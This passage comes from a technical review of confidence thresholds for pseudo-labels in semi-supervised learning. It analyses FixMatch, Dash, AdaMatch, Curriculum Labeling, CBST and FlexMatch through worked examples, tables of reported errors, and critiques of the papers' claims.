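| 0.95 | 9.0% | 15.9% |
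| 0.99 | 0.3% | 4.9% |

A photograph passes a strict threshold only if it lies far from the midpoint. Few dogs do, because they cluster tightly around +1. The cats are more spread out, so more of them pass. At τ = 0.95, a model would be trained on nearly twice as many cats as dogs, although the two are equally common in the data.

In this example, as τ rises, the balance first improves, becomes nearly even around 0.88, and then tips the other way. Wang and colleagues' statement that the imbalance grows with τ is therefore true only for part of the range. The best single cut here is at about 0.17, rather than at the midpoint, which they call the best linear boundary. The midpoint is best only when the standard deviations are equal.

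Setting a separate threshold for each class can correct the imbalance. Lowering the threshold for dogs to about 0.92 and leaving it at 0.95 for cats would give equal numbers of dog and cat labels. Accuracy would fall very little, since the error rate among accepted dog labels would stay just under 4%.

Lowering the threshold is less attractive when classes are hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues prove that the classifier accepts fewer examples as the means move closer together, and they recommend a moderate threshold in that case. With means of −0.5 and +0.5, standard deviations of 1, β = 2 and τ = 0.95, utilization falls from 32.5% to 19.0% and impurity rises from 2.1% to 12.8%. Lowering τ to 0.90 would bring utilization back to 32.5%, but about one in six accepted labels would be wrong. A low acceptance rate for a difficult class may be a reason to lower the threshold, but it is also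 a sign that the extra labels will be poor.

### When the boundary is wrong

Wang and colleagues fix their model's decision boundary at the midpoint, so wrong pseudo-labels never move it and the model cannot show confirmation bias. The theorem gives the number of labels that a threshold would accept, but does not describe the classifier trained on them.

Oymak and Gulcu analyze a version in which the classifier can be wrong. Their two classes are clouds of points in many dimensions, centered on opposite sides of the origin. A linear classifier is a direction in this space, and the best one points from one center to the other. Training on a small labeled sample gives a direction that is partly off. The classifier then labels new points, accepts those that lie at least a distance Γ from its boundary, and averages them (with the sign of each point set by its pseudo-label) to get a new direction.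 Their result amounts to

new direction = (1 − 2ν)·(true direction) + σΛ·(old direction) + sampling noise

where ν is the impurity and σ the standard deviation of each cloud. The factor Λ measures how strongly the accepted points lean toward the old direction by chance. A stricter threshold lowers ν, which helps. It also leaves fewer points to average, which increases the sampling noise. And it raises Λ, because the points that pass are the ones whose random variation happens to agree with the classifier. That third effect is a form of confirmation bias, and it occurs even when the accepted labels are correct.

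A threshold can make the labels much more accurate while barely changing the error of the classifier trained on them. Suppose σ is 1 and the first classifier has a correlation of 0.5 with the true direction, which gives it an error rate of 30.9%. Setting Γ to 1 reduces the impurity from 30.9% to 17.8%. If the classifier already pointed in the true direction, the same threshold would leave only 4.4% of the accepted labels wrong. With unlimited unlabeled data, one round of training on the first classifier's accepted points gives an error of 22.5%, compared with 22.1% without a threshold. With only as many unlabeled points as dimensions, the threshold helps slightly, lowering the error from 29.8% to 29.3%.

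In a harder variant, there is no gap between the classes and many points lie close to the true boundary. Oymak and Gulcu prove that a least-squares classifier trained on its own labels in this setting keeps its old direction at every threshold, even with unlimited data. Penalizing large weights or stopping after one step does improve the classifier. They also found that three rounds of training on fresh unlabeled data worked noticeably better than many rounds on the same data, and they attribute the difference to confirmation bias.

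The best rule may also depend on the number of rounds of self-training. Takahashi (2022), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers on High-Dimensional Gaussian Mixture*, analyzed repeated self-training with a method from statistical physics that is usually accurate but lacks a full proof. Selecting confident examples and using nearly one-hot labels helped when there were few rounds, while soft labels and small updates worked better over many rounds. When the classes differed greatly in size, plain self-training did much worse than training on the true labels, though still better than training on the labeled data alone.

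### Can different thresholds give the same loss?

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MTSSL*, use the two-class model to explain why methods with very different thresholds often reach similar accuracy. They start from an ideal loss L*, which includes every unlabeled example that the model labels correctly and leaves out all the others. The actual loss includes only examples above the threshold. It consists of a part from correct labels, L_C, and a part from wrong ones, L_W. The gap between the ideal and the actual loss is

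|L* − (L_C + L_W)| = |(L* − L_C) − L_W|

Raising the threshold τ removes both correct and wrong labels, so L* − L_C grows while L_W shrinks. A strict threshold and a lenient one can therefore leave gaps of the same size, and Liu and colleagues conclude that training does not need a precise value of τ. Their method adjusts τ by gradient descent.

The decomposition is correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion. The classifier with β = 2 labels 841 of 1,000 photographs correctly and 159 wrongly. If we assume for simplicity that every example has the same loss, accepting all the labels makes the actual loss too large by 159 examples' worth. At τ = 0.79, the classifier accepts 634 correct labels and 49 wrong ones, and the loss is too small by the same amount, although the accepted labels contain less than a third as many mistakes. At τ = 0.66, the gap is zero because 92 wrong labels offset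 92 missing correct ones.

Training updates the weights using the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss changes as the weights change. A wrong label pushes the model toward the wrong class, while the missing correct label would have pushed it toward the right one. Equal loss values can therefore lead to quite different models.

The theory's printed formulas for the numbers of correct and wrong labels omit the factor of ½ that two equally common classes require. For the example above with no threshold, they give 1,683 correct labels among 1,000 photographs. The omission doesn't affect the finding that the numbers of correct and wrong labels both fall as τ rises.

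A more serious problem is the claim that L_C settles near P_C · L*, where P_C is the fraction of all unlabeled examples whose labels are accepted and correct. If the classifier accepts everything, L_C and L* cover the same examples and must be equal in the long run. But P_C is then 0.84, so the formula gives a value for L_C that is 16% too low. The formula also uses the same average loss for confident and unconfident examples, although confident ones usually have a lower loss.

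Finally, L* is a questionable target. It covers only the examples that the model already labels correctly, so it does not reward correcting the others.

The choice of τ can affect the error substantially. Wang and colleagues ran FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels and found an error of 7.47% at τ = 0.95, 15.61% at 0.75 and 16.29% at 0.5. The error then fell to 11.76% at 0.25, which we wouldn't expect from a simple trade-off between the quantity and quality of labels.

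## Raising, lowering or ranking: thresholds that follow a schedule

Amini and colleagues point out that the best threshold may differ at every round of self-training. A rising threshold accepts many pseudo-labels early and filters more strictly later, while a falling one starts strict and loosens. A percentile rule ranks the unlabeled examples by confidence and accepts a set share from the top, such as 20%, however high or low their confidence is. Researchers have reported gains from all three, although rising and falling thresholds seem to rest on opposite ideas.

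### A rising threshold in Dash

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *Dash*, filter examples by their loss. They first train on the labeled examples alone and compute the average loss on them, ρ̂. After that, an unlabeled example enters training at step t only if its loss is no more than

ρₜ = C · ρ̂ / γᵗ⁻¹

Here C is a constant just above 1, and γ sets how fast the bound shrinks. In the experiments, Dash accepts everything for the first 10 epochs. It then applies the bound and divides it by 1.27 every 9 epochs until the bound reaches 0.05, where it stays.

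A shrinking bound on the loss is a rising threshold on confidence. With a one-hot pseudo-label, a loss of at most ρ means a probability of at least exp(−ρ) for the labeled class. FixMatch's threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a loss of 0.051. If ρ̂ is 1, the schedule runs as follows:

| Epochs completed | Bound on the loss | Equivalent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 37 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
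| 64 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 91 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 127 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Training lasts 1,024 epochs, so the threshold would rise for about the first eighth and then stay near FixMatch's value.

Even then the two rules differ, because FixMatch checks confidence on the light copy of an image and Dash computes the loss on the heavy copy. The cat photograph from earlier passes FixMatch's threshold on the light copy, but its loss on the heavy copy is 0.51, so Dash would drop it after 37 epochs. Late in training, Dash uses only images whose heavy copies the model already classifies with about 95% confidence, so the model learns little from each one. Dash also averages the loss over only the accepted images, which gives each one more weight than FixMatch would.

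Xu and colleagues prove that a version of the method converges. Let F(w) be the expected loss of a model with weights w on correctly labeled data. After T steps, with probability at least 1 − (4T + 1)δ,

F(w) ≤ ρ̂ / γᵀ

where δ is a small number chosen in advance. The loss thus shrinks as fast as the bound does. Reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples, the same rate as supervised training under similar conditions. The theorem assumes the following:

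- A fixed share of the unlabeled examples follows the same distribution as the labeled data. The rest follow a second distribution, which stands for wrong pseudo-labels.
- Once the model is fairly good, examples from the second distribution rarely have a loss below F(w), and they do so less and less often as the model improves.
- The loss is smooth, has bounded gradients and can reach zero. Wherever it is above zero the gradient is large enough to make progress: ‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ 2μF(w) for some positive μ.
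- The batch grows by a factor of γ at each step. At γ = 1.27 it would double about every three steps.

The second assumption excludes confirmation bias, in which a model that has trained on its own mistakes gives them a low loss, so they pass the filter. The theorem therefore covers the case where wrong labels can be identified by their high loss, but it gives no reason to expect that they can be. The proof also leaves out augmentation, and the experiments keep the batch size fixed.

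Dash did better than FixMatch, most clearly on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, where the error fell from 49.95% to 44.83%. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels it fell from 11.39% to 9.16%, but results there varied by more than three points between runs. The schedule may not explain all of the improvement, since Dash also uses sharpened soft labels until the bound reaches 0.05.

How fast the threshold rose made little difference to the error. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues got errors of 4.85%, 4.76%, 4.99% and 4.82% with γ at 1.01, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. These values give very different schedules. At 1.01, a loss bound that started at 1 would fall only to 0.33 by the end of training, equivalent to a confidence of 0.72. At 1.3, the equivalent confidence would reach 0.95 within 120 epochs. Fixed thresholds of 0.75 and 0.95 also gave almost the same error in the FixMatch sweep.

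### A threshold relative to the labeled data

Berthelot, Roelofs and colleagues (2021), in *AdaMatch*, let the model's confidence on labeled images set the pace. Their threshold is

c = τ · (mean confidence on the lightly altered labeled images in the batch)

with τ = 0.9. If the mean confidence is 0.60, an unlabeled image needs 0.54 to pass, and if it is 0.95, the image needs 0.855. The threshold rises as the model fits the labeled data, but it can never exceed 0.9.

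Berthelot and colleagues designed the rule for domain adaptation, where the labeled and unlabeled images differ in kind, such as labeled clip art and unlabeled sketches. On six such pairs with 345 classes, removing the relative threshold cut average accuracy from 26.3% to 23.2%. Removing distribution alignment cut it to 17.7%, so alignment mattered more than the threshold. In ordinary semi-supervised learning, AdaMatch as a whole improved less over FixMatch with distribution alignment.

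Confidence on labeled training data is an unreliable basis for a threshold, because the model was trained on those labels. A network can soon memorize 40 labels. Its mean confidence on them then approaches 1, and the relative threshold becomes a fixed 0.9. Dash has a similar weakness, because its bound starts at its strictest value if the labeled loss is already close to 0.05 after the warm-up.

Recent work on segmentation has measured this gap. *ThreshGuide* (2026), a method for outlining abdominal organs, found higher confidence in the correct class on labeled scans than on validation scans, for every organ and at every stage of training. A threshold based only on the labeled scans would therefore reject too many pseudo-labels. In *CW-BASS v2*, Tarubinga (2026) found that a model's confident predictions on a set of varied scenes were right 98.4% of the time on training images and 89.3%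 of the time on held-out images.

### Percentile rules and restarts

Cascante-Bonilla, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Labeling*, use no fixed confidence level. Their procedure has five rounds:

1. Train a classifier on the labeled images.
2. Label every unlabeled image and rank them all by confidence.
3. Accept the top 20%.
4. Discard the classifier and train a new one from scratch on the labeled and accepted images.
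5. Relabel and rank everything with the new classifier, accept the top 40%, and continue in steps of 20 points until the training set includes every image.

Each round selects from the whole pool again, so an image accepted in one round can be dropped or given a different label in the next.

The early rounds train on fairly clean labels because a classifier's most confident predictions are more often correct. In *DMT*, a classifier trained on 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images mislabeled 12.90% of a sample of 1,000 other images, but under 3% of the 40% it was most confident about. Even the top 20% contained some errors, so ranking does not remove confident mistakes.

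Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues compared the growing share with fixed thresholds on CIFAR-10, using 4,000 labels and mild augmentation. Training on the labels alone gave an error of 18.25%. In the first round, a threshold of 0.9 accepted about 35,000 images and reduced the error to 15.25%, slightly better than the 15.41% from the growing share, which began with the top 20%. But after five rounds, the error was 12.92% with the fixed threshold and 8.92% with the growing share. A threshold of 0.9995 accepted at most about 17,000 images in any round and finished at 15.29%. Heavy augmentation narrowed the gap, reducing the error to 6.21% with a threshold of 0.9 and 5.27% with the growing share. FixMatch's published error with the same number of labels is 4.26%.

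The restart has its own ablation. Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues ran the same rounds but continued training the previous model instead of discarding it:

| Round | Share accepted | Error with restart (%) | Error without restart (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0% | 15.42 | 15.30 |
| 1 | 20% | 10.04 | 9.85 |
| 2 | 40% | 8.56 | 7.99 |
| 3 | 60% | 7.03 | 7.20 |
| 4 | 80% | 6.22 | 6.55 |
| 5 | 100% | 5.41 | 6.42 |

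The continued model was ahead in the first two rounds, although the paper describes restarting as consistently better in each round. Restarting helped from the third round on, and most of all in the last, where the continued model improved by only 0.13 points. We would expect this pattern if mistakes from early rounds persist in the weights, but the evidence is weak because the comparison covers one data set, with no reported spread between runs.

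A percentile rule only needs pseudo-labels to be ranked, so it works even when a model produces no class probabilities. *Semi-rPPG* (2025), which recovers physiological signals from video, ranks its pseudo-labels by signal-to-noise ratio and accepts a growing share of them. In speech recognition, *Censer* (2022) divides training into K stages and uses the top k/K of its pseudo-labels in stage k. The stages vary in length because, with equal stages, the model overfits the examples that enter first and underfits those that enter last. *Revisiting Self-Training with Regularized Pseudo-Labeling for Tabular Data* (2023) applies Curriculum Labeling to tabular data, where fixed thresholds had been the norm, and reports good results with several kinds of model.

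### Ranking within each class

Ranking all predictions together by confidence favors easy classes. If a model is much more confident about roads than bicycles, the top 20% of pixels in a street scene may contain no bicycles. Training on those pixels makes the model even more confident about roads. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation via Class-Balanced Self-training* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with class-balanced self-training (CBST), which it uses to adapt models trained on computer-generated street scenes to real photographs.

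CBST ranks the pixels predicted as each class by confidence and accepts the same share from the top of each ranking. If the share is 20%, the threshold for bicycles is the confidence of the pixel one-fifth of the way down the bicycle ranking. The share starts at 20%, grows by 5 points a round and stops at 50%. Each round continues training the model from the previous round.

The thresholds also influence which label a pixel gets. CBST divides each class probability by that class's threshold, picks the class with the largest ratio, and accepts the pixel if that ratio is above 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.98 for road and 0.40 for bicycle, and a pixel has a probability of 0.52 for road and 0.45 for bicycle. The ratios are 0.53 and 1.13, so the pixel enters training as a bicycle even though road has the higher probability. This helps when the model's bicycle probabilities are too low, but otherwise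 it adds errors.

In tests by Zou and colleagues, CBST outperformed a single ranking on classes that had transferred poorly at first, such as walls, riders and motorcycles. It cannot help with a class the model never predicts, because it selects pseudo-labels from the pixels predicted as that class.

### Why opposite schedules can both work

A rising confidence threshold does not necessarily accept fewer examples, because the number accepted depends on how the threshold moves relative to the model's confidence. In the two-class model described earlier, accepting a constant share of the photographs required a higher threshold the more confident the classifier was. If confidence grows during training, even a percentile rule with a fixed share therefore raises the confidence threshold.

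That suggests a way to reconcile the results. In Curriculum Labeling, the labels stay fixed within a round, and a new model trained on more data produces the labels for the next round. If the new model is more accurate than the last one, examples further down its ranking have better labels, so it makes sense to accept more of them. *Pseudo-Labeled Auto-Curriculum Learning for Semi-Supervised Keypoint Localization* (2022), a paper on locating body parts in images, reports that pseudo-labels improved over successive rounds, with little further gain after six.

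In FixMatch and Dash, the model relabels each image every time it appears in training. *DMT* argues that this makes errors accumulate, because the mistakes change after every update and the model keeps fitting new ones. Training on one-hot labels also inflates confidence, and a rising threshold compensates for that.

The restart ablation only partly supports this explanation. Loosening the threshold also worked without restarts, reducing the error from 15.30% to 6.42%, and CBST never restarts. Retraining in separate rounds seems to matter more than starting each round from scratch.

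*μMatch* (2026) provides a more direct test, in continuous training on electron microscope images. It compares fixed thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with thresholds that rise from 0.5 to 0.9 over half or all of training. Another threshold starts at 0.5, jumps to 0.9 and then falls whenever progress stalls. For outlining neurons, a slow rise was best, because a high threshold at the start rejected nearly everything. For mitochondria, the results did not differ significantly, and a fixed 0.9 had the best overall result.

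*CGSA* (2026) is a counterexample. It adapts an object detector to new scenes by training it continuously on labels from a moving average of the model. Lowering the threshold from 0.55 to 0.40 along a cosine curve gave a mean average precision (a standard detection score) of 53.2, compared with 50.9 for the best fixed threshold. A different falling curve over the same range gave only 50.5, so the shape of the curve mattered as much as lowering the threshold. A third schedule, listed as falling, scored 48.8, but its printed formula rises from 0.40 to 0.55. If the code matches the formula, raising the threshold did worse here than fixing it at 0.50.

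The detector had already trained on labeled images from another setting, so its first labels were probably better than those of a network trained on 40 examples. Thresholds near 0.5 worked well, which also suggests that its scores were not concentrated near 1. *ThreshGuide* also lowers its thresholds during training, but it bases them on the measured error for each organ, so they fall only when the model has improved.

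A schedule can also have almost no effect because the model is so confident from the start. *CW-BASS* (2025) set its threshold from the model's current confidence, to filter out low-confidence predictions as the model learns. Tarubinga tested that approach with a large pretrained model, which gave 98% of pixels in the PASCAL VOC photographs a confidence of at least 0.95, compared with 53% for an older network. The adaptive threshold stayed between 0.300 and 0.331, so nearly every pixel passed. A modified version that limited the accepted share scored 82.32 for overlap with the true regions, while a fixed threshold of 0.95 scored 87.40. The model was most overconfident on the few pixels below 0.95, so accepting them mainly added errors.

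*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) gives another reason to tighten the threshold, besides inflated confidence in the labeler. It deals with data sets in which some of the given labels are wrong, and it only raises its selection threshold, on the grounds that a model eventually fits the wrong labels too.

Lowering the threshold therefore tends to work better when training is split into separate rounds, while starting low and raising it tends to work better when a weak model is trained continuously. The second tendency is less certain, given the *CGSA* result and the lack of any difference for mitochondria. A much better test would be to compare raising and lowering the threshold on the same data, with and without restarts.

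### Choosing a schedule

A fixed threshold is the baseline for judging a schedule, since it did as well as any schedule on mitochondria and better than the adaptive rules on PASCAL VOC. A schedule is worth trying when the fixed threshold excludes most of the data for a long time, or when the error stops falling while many examples remain unused.

| Rule | Where it fits | Reasonable start | Warning signs |
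|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | One continuous run with low confidence at first | No filter for a few epochs, then a gradual rise to about 0.95 | The threshold is near its final value from the start; utilization drops late in training and the error does not improve |
| Falling | A labeler that is already fairly accurate and whose confidence is well spread | The best fixed threshold, lowered slightly over training | Almost nothing passes at first; newly accepted labels are often wrong |
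| Percentile | Separate rounds, or scores that are not probabilities | Top 20%, growing by 20 points a round, with restarts | The error stalls between rounds; confidence at the cutoff falls sharply; a few classes fill the accepted set |

A falling schedule can do worse than a fixed threshold if it starts too high. In *CGSA*, starting at 0.80 instead of 0.55 lowered the score from 53.2 to 45.7, well below the score of every fixed threshold tested. A percentile rule risks accepting too many bad labels, because it accepts its full share even when the labeler is poor. Curriculum Labeling eventually accepts every image, so CBST, which stops at 50%, is safer if the least confident labels are bad. Curriculum Labeling also requires six full training runs, including the first one on labeled data alone.

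Tarubinga proposes a check for choosing between a strict and an adaptive threshold. It sets aside 5% of the labeled images and measures how often predictions above τ are right. If the accuracy is at least τ, the strict threshold is kept; otherwise the adaptive one is used. The check picked the better rule for all six models tested, but the adaptive rule was better in only one case, by 1.5 points, and that result comes from a single run. In segmentation, a few held-out images supply many thousands of labeled pixels, but for a classifier with 40 labeled images, 5% is only two images, too few to estimate accuracy.

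## Setting thresholds by class from counts of confident predictions

CBST sets a threshold for each class by ranking the predictions for that class. FlexMatch instead counts each class's confident predictions and gives classes with fewer of them lower thresholds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this method curriculum pseudo-labeling, and it is the one addition FlexMatch makes to FixMatch.

Ideally, the threshold for each class would be τ multiplied by the model's accuracy on that class. At τ = 0.95, a class with 60% accuracy would then have a threshold of 0.57, and more of its images would enter training. But measuring accuracy requires holding labeled images out of training, and measuring it at every step would slow training considerably. Counting confident predictions adds almost no computation, because FixMatch already computes the predictions.

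### From counts to thresholds

The algorithm sets the thresholds in four steps:

1. For each class c, count the unlabeled images that the model assigns to c with confidence above τ. Call this count n(c).
2. Divide by the largest count: r(c) = n(c) / max n.
3. Apply the convex map M(x) = x / (2 − x), which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and lowers everything in between.
4. Multiply by τ: T(c) = M(r(c)) · τ.

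An image enters training if the model's confidence on its lightly augmented copy is above the threshold for the predicted class. The rest of the algorithm is the same as in FixMatch.

Suppose there are 1,000 unlabeled images and three classes, and τ is 0.95.

| Class | Confident predictions | Ratio r | After the map | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| B | 200 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
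| C | 50 | 0.125 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

With three classes, the largest probability is always at least one-third, so the thresholds for B and C filter out nothing. If the model gives an image probabilities of 0.33 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.33 for C, it trains on that image with a one-hot label for B. The image does not add to B's count, because only predictions above 0.95 are counted.

With three classes, a class's threshold begins to filter predictions only when that class has about 52% as many confident predictions as the leading class. With ten classes, the figure is 19%. In both cases, a class needs 69% of the leading class's count to reach a threshold of 0.5, and 97% to reach 0.9.

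This arithmetic helps explain why Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a lower limit of 0.5 on the thresholds slightly improved performance. They suggest that the limit helps by keeping wrong labels out early in training, but they omitted it from FlexMatch to avoid adding another setting. In the example, the limit would exclude every image whose top class has less than half the probability. With only two classes, it would have no effect, because the top class always has at least half.

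The map can also overcorrect. In the earlier two-class model with tightly clustered dogs and more varied cats, lowering the dog threshold from 0.95 to about 0.92 was enough to balance the labels. Without the warm-up described below, FlexMatch's formula would lower it to 0.375, which filters nothing. Dog labels would then cover 56.8% of the photographs, and about 14% of those labels would be wrong, compared with under 4% at 0.92.

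In practice, the algorithm marks each image with the class of its latest prediction above τ and counts the marks, instead of rechecking every image at each step. A later confident prediction can change the mark, but a loss of confidence does not remove it. The counts therefore include images the model is no longer confident about, and the total number of marked images never falls.

### The warm-up

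Early in training the counts are small and unreliable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues noticed that a new model may assign most images to a single class, depending on its random starting weights. They therefore change the denominator in step 2. If N is the number of unlabeled images, the ratio becomes

r(c) = n(c) / max{max n, N − Σ n}

where N − Σ n is the number of images that the model has never labeled with confidence above τ. This number replaces the largest count for as long as it is the larger of the two.

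Suppose the three classes have counts of 8, 4 and 1. Without the warm-up, the thresholds would be 0.95, 0.32 and 0.06, based on just 13 predictions. With it, the denominator is 987, the number of unmarked images, so all three thresholds are below 0.01 and every image enters training. When the counts reach 400, 200 and 50, the 350 unmarked images are fewer than the largest count, so the warm-up is over.

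The warm-up can last until the model has marked nearly all the images. If all classes are equally common and progress at the same rate, the formula gives these thresholds at τ = 0.95:

| Share of images marked | Threshold with 10 classes | Threshold with 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.93 |

In practice, classes progress unevenly, and a class that is far ahead ends the warm-up sooner. Even so, with 100 classes FlexMatch may accept almost every pseudo-label for much of training, so its thresholds rise over time as well as varying by class.

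### Ablations and early training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the three main design choices with four labels per class:

- **Upper limit.** Of five values of τ on CIFAR-10, the best was around 0.95, and accuracy fell on either side. In FlexMatch τ both caps the thresholds and defines a confident prediction, so the test does not show which role matters more.
- **Map.** The convex map did best, a straight line came second, and a concave curve, ln(x + 1)/ln 2, did worst. For a class with half the leader's count, these give thresholds of 0.32, 0.475 and 0.56, so the map with the lowest thresholds won.
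- **Warm-up.** It improved accuracy by about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and about 1 point on CIFAR-100. FlexMatch's error on CIFAR-100 varied by 1.62 points over three runs, so the second gain could be chance.

FlexMatch uses a convex map because the ratios fluctuate early in training and barely change later. A convex curve is flat at the low end and steep near 1, so the thresholds are steadier at first and more responsive once a class is well learned. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, a 2026 paper that includes FlexMatch among its base algorithms, describes the linear version instead, so anyone comparing implementations should check which map the code uses.

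FlexMatch's clearest benefit is faster training. On CIFAR-10, it reached 94.29% accuracy after 200,000 steps, compared with 56.35% for FixMatch. FlexMatch's accuracy at that point was already higher than FixMatch's after a million steps. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, FlexMatch passed FixMatch's final result after 50,000 steps.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute FlexMatch's faster training to its attention to difficult classes, but part of the speedup could come from accepting more labels early on, since the warm-up lowers every threshold. The lowest fixed thresholds gave the highest errors in the FixMatch sweep, so a fairer test would give FixMatch a single threshold that rises at the same pace as FlexMatch's average.

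### When a class is rare rather than hard

FlexMatch treats a low count of confident predictions for a class as a sign that the model has not learned that class well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues state that this holds when the classes in the unlabeled data are about equal in size. If they are not, a low count may only mean that the class is rare.

Suppose the 1,000 images show 800 cats, 100 dogs and 100 rabbits, and the model labels nearly all of them correctly with confidence above 0.95. The counts are about 800, 100 and 100, so the thresholds are 0.95 for cats and 0.06 for the other two classes. Further training can't raise the two lower thresholds, because there are no more dogs or rabbits to find. If the model mistakes a blurry cat for a rabbit with confidence 0.40, the image is used in training with the wrong label. If a class is one-third as common as the largest, a threshold based on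 correct predictions can't exceed 0.19.

The house numbers in SVHN are unbalanced in this way, and FlexMatch did much worse than FixMatch on them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also added the class-wise thresholds to plain pseudo-labeling and to UDA. These are the error rates on SVHN without and with them:

| Method | Form of label | 40 labels: without → with (%) | 1,000 labels: without → with (%) |
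|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | One-hot | 3.81 → 8.19 | 1.96 → 6.72 |
| Pseudo-labeling | One-hot | 64.61 → 63.21 | 9.40 → 12.05 |
| UDA | Sharpened soft | 5.12 → 3.42 | 1.89 → 2.02 |

The 40-label results are noisy, with FlexMatch's error varying by 3.20 points over three runs. At 1,000 labels it varied by only 0.30 points, so FlexMatch's failure there is clear. These figures use each run's best checkpoint. With 1,000 labels, the median error over the last 20 checkpoints was 12.90% for FlexMatch and 2.06% for FixMatch. FlexMatch evidently got worse as training went on, even with more labeled data.

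Zhang, Wang and colleagues think the thresholds for the less common digits stayed low even after the model had learned those digits, so wrong labels kept entering throughout training. The loss on these classes fluctuated strongly, which fits this explanation. They add that digits are easy to classify, so FixMatch soon becomes confident and keeping its threshold at 0.95 does little harm.

Chen, Tao and colleagues argue instead that FlexMatch accepts too many wrong labels early in training, and that these hold back later learning. The warm-up makes this plausible, particularly as SVHN has about 600,000 unlabeled images. At 448 images a step, the model needs about 1,350 steps to see each image once, compared with about 110 on CIFAR-10. The late rise in error fits the first explanation better, but both could be true. Running FlexMatch on SVHN without the warm-up, and again with a floor of 0.5,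 would help distinguish the two explanations.

Neither explanation accounts for UDA, which used the same kind of class-wise thresholds on the same digits without much harm. The reason may be that UDA used soft labels. It sharpened them at a temperature of 0.5, which turns a prediction of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 into about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. If that prediction is wrong, the soft label misleads the model much less than a one-hot label would. Low thresholds may therefore be safer with soft labels, although UDA also differs from FixMatch in its value of τ.

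### Other unbalanced data

Class imbalance does not always make FlexMatch worse than FixMatch. *BEM* (2024) compares the two on long-tailed versions of the usual test sets, in which a few classes have most of the examples. On CIFAR-10 with the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest, FlexMatch was 79.2% accurate and FixMatch 77.5%. On CIFAR-100 with a ratio of 10, FlexMatch was 62.1% accurate and FixMatch 56.5%. Chen, Tao and colleagues found almost no difference on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 100, where one method had an error rate of 25.11% and the other 25.51%.

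This may be because FixMatch does badly on the rare classes in these photographs, which leaves room for lower thresholds to improve the results. On SVHN, where FixMatch's error was already about 2%, lower thresholds mostly added incorrect pseudo-labels.

Results on three-dimensional shapes are also mixed. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2022), in *Class-Level Confidence Based 3D Semi-Supervised Learning*, compared the two methods on ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed objects that includes 563 airplanes and 59 bowls. With 10% of the labels, FlexMatch raised overall accuracy from 85.5% to 86.2%, but the average of the per-class accuracies fell from 79.4% to 78.7%. Accuracy seems to have risen on the common classes and fallen on the rare ones, the opposite of what FlexMatch is meant to do. On a set of scanned real objects with 5% of the labels, both measures improved by four points or more. The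 paper doesn't report the spread between runs for either comparison, so the small differences on ModelNet40 may be noise.

Chen, Jing and colleagues also found that the model was more accurate on some rare classes than on common ones, so class size does not reliably indicate difficulty. They replaced the count with the average confidence of the images predicted as each class, which does not depend directly on the number of those images. With only this change, FixMatch's average per-class accuracy on ModelNet40 rose from 79.4% to 81.7%. Chen and Li (2024), in *DyConfidMatch*, plotted FlexMatch's final thresholds on the same data and found them very low and uneven. They also caution that confidence-based class thresholds work less well on ordinary two-dimensional images.

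If the class sizes are known, a simpler remedy would be to divide each count by its class's expected size before comparing classes. In the example with 800 cats, all three ratios would then be close to 1, and all three thresholds would be close to 0.95.

### Balancing the predictions directly

FlexMatch makes the accepted labels more even across classes, and there are more direct ways to do that. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried one by adding a loss to FixMatch that penalizes uneven average predictions. For C classes, with p̂(c) the model's average probability for class c over a batch, the loss is

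L = Σ (1/C) · log((1/C) / p̂(c))

where the sum runs over the classes. It is zero when the average prediction is uniform and grows as the average moves away from that.

On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, this uniformity loss gave an error of 7.16%, slightly better than FixMatch's 7.47% but much worse than FlexMatch's 4.97%. Balance alone does not seem to explain FlexMatch's gain there, although the reported results cover only one version of the loss. The loss also assumes that every batch is balanced. With ten equally common classes, a random batch of 448 images contains about 45 from each, give or take six. With 100 classes, it contains about four or five from each, give or take two, so a penalty on each batch would partly penalize random variation in which images were drawn.

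Distribution alignment avoids this problem by using a running average and adjusting the predictions themselves. *ReMixMatch* (2019) introduced it because forcing equal predictions makes little sense when the classes are not equally common. It estimates the true class frequencies p(c) from the labeled data, and averages the model's predictions on unlabeled images over the last 128 batches to get p̃(c). It then rescales each prediction q:

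q̃(c) = q(c) · p(c)/p̃(c), divided by the sum over all classes

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, but the model's average prediction is 0.70 for cat and 0.30 for dog. Alignment changes a prediction of 0.97 for cat to 0.93, and one of 0.90 for dog to just over 0.95. When Sohn and colleagues added alignment to FixMatch, they applied the threshold to the rescaled prediction. At τ = 0.95, the cat prediction would no longer pass and the dog prediction would. This has the same effect as applying thresholds of about 0.98 for cats and 0.89 for dogs to the original predictions. Unlike FlexMatch, alignment can raise a class's effective threshold above τ when the model predicts that class too often.

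Alignment can also change a label. With the same averages, a prediction of 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog becomes 0.34 for cat and 0.66 for dog. Chen, Tao and colleagues argue that this probably creates more wrong pseudo-labels when the labels are one-hot, while soft labels, as in ReMixMatch, are less affected. A low threshold would keep these borderline cases, most of which a strict threshold removes.

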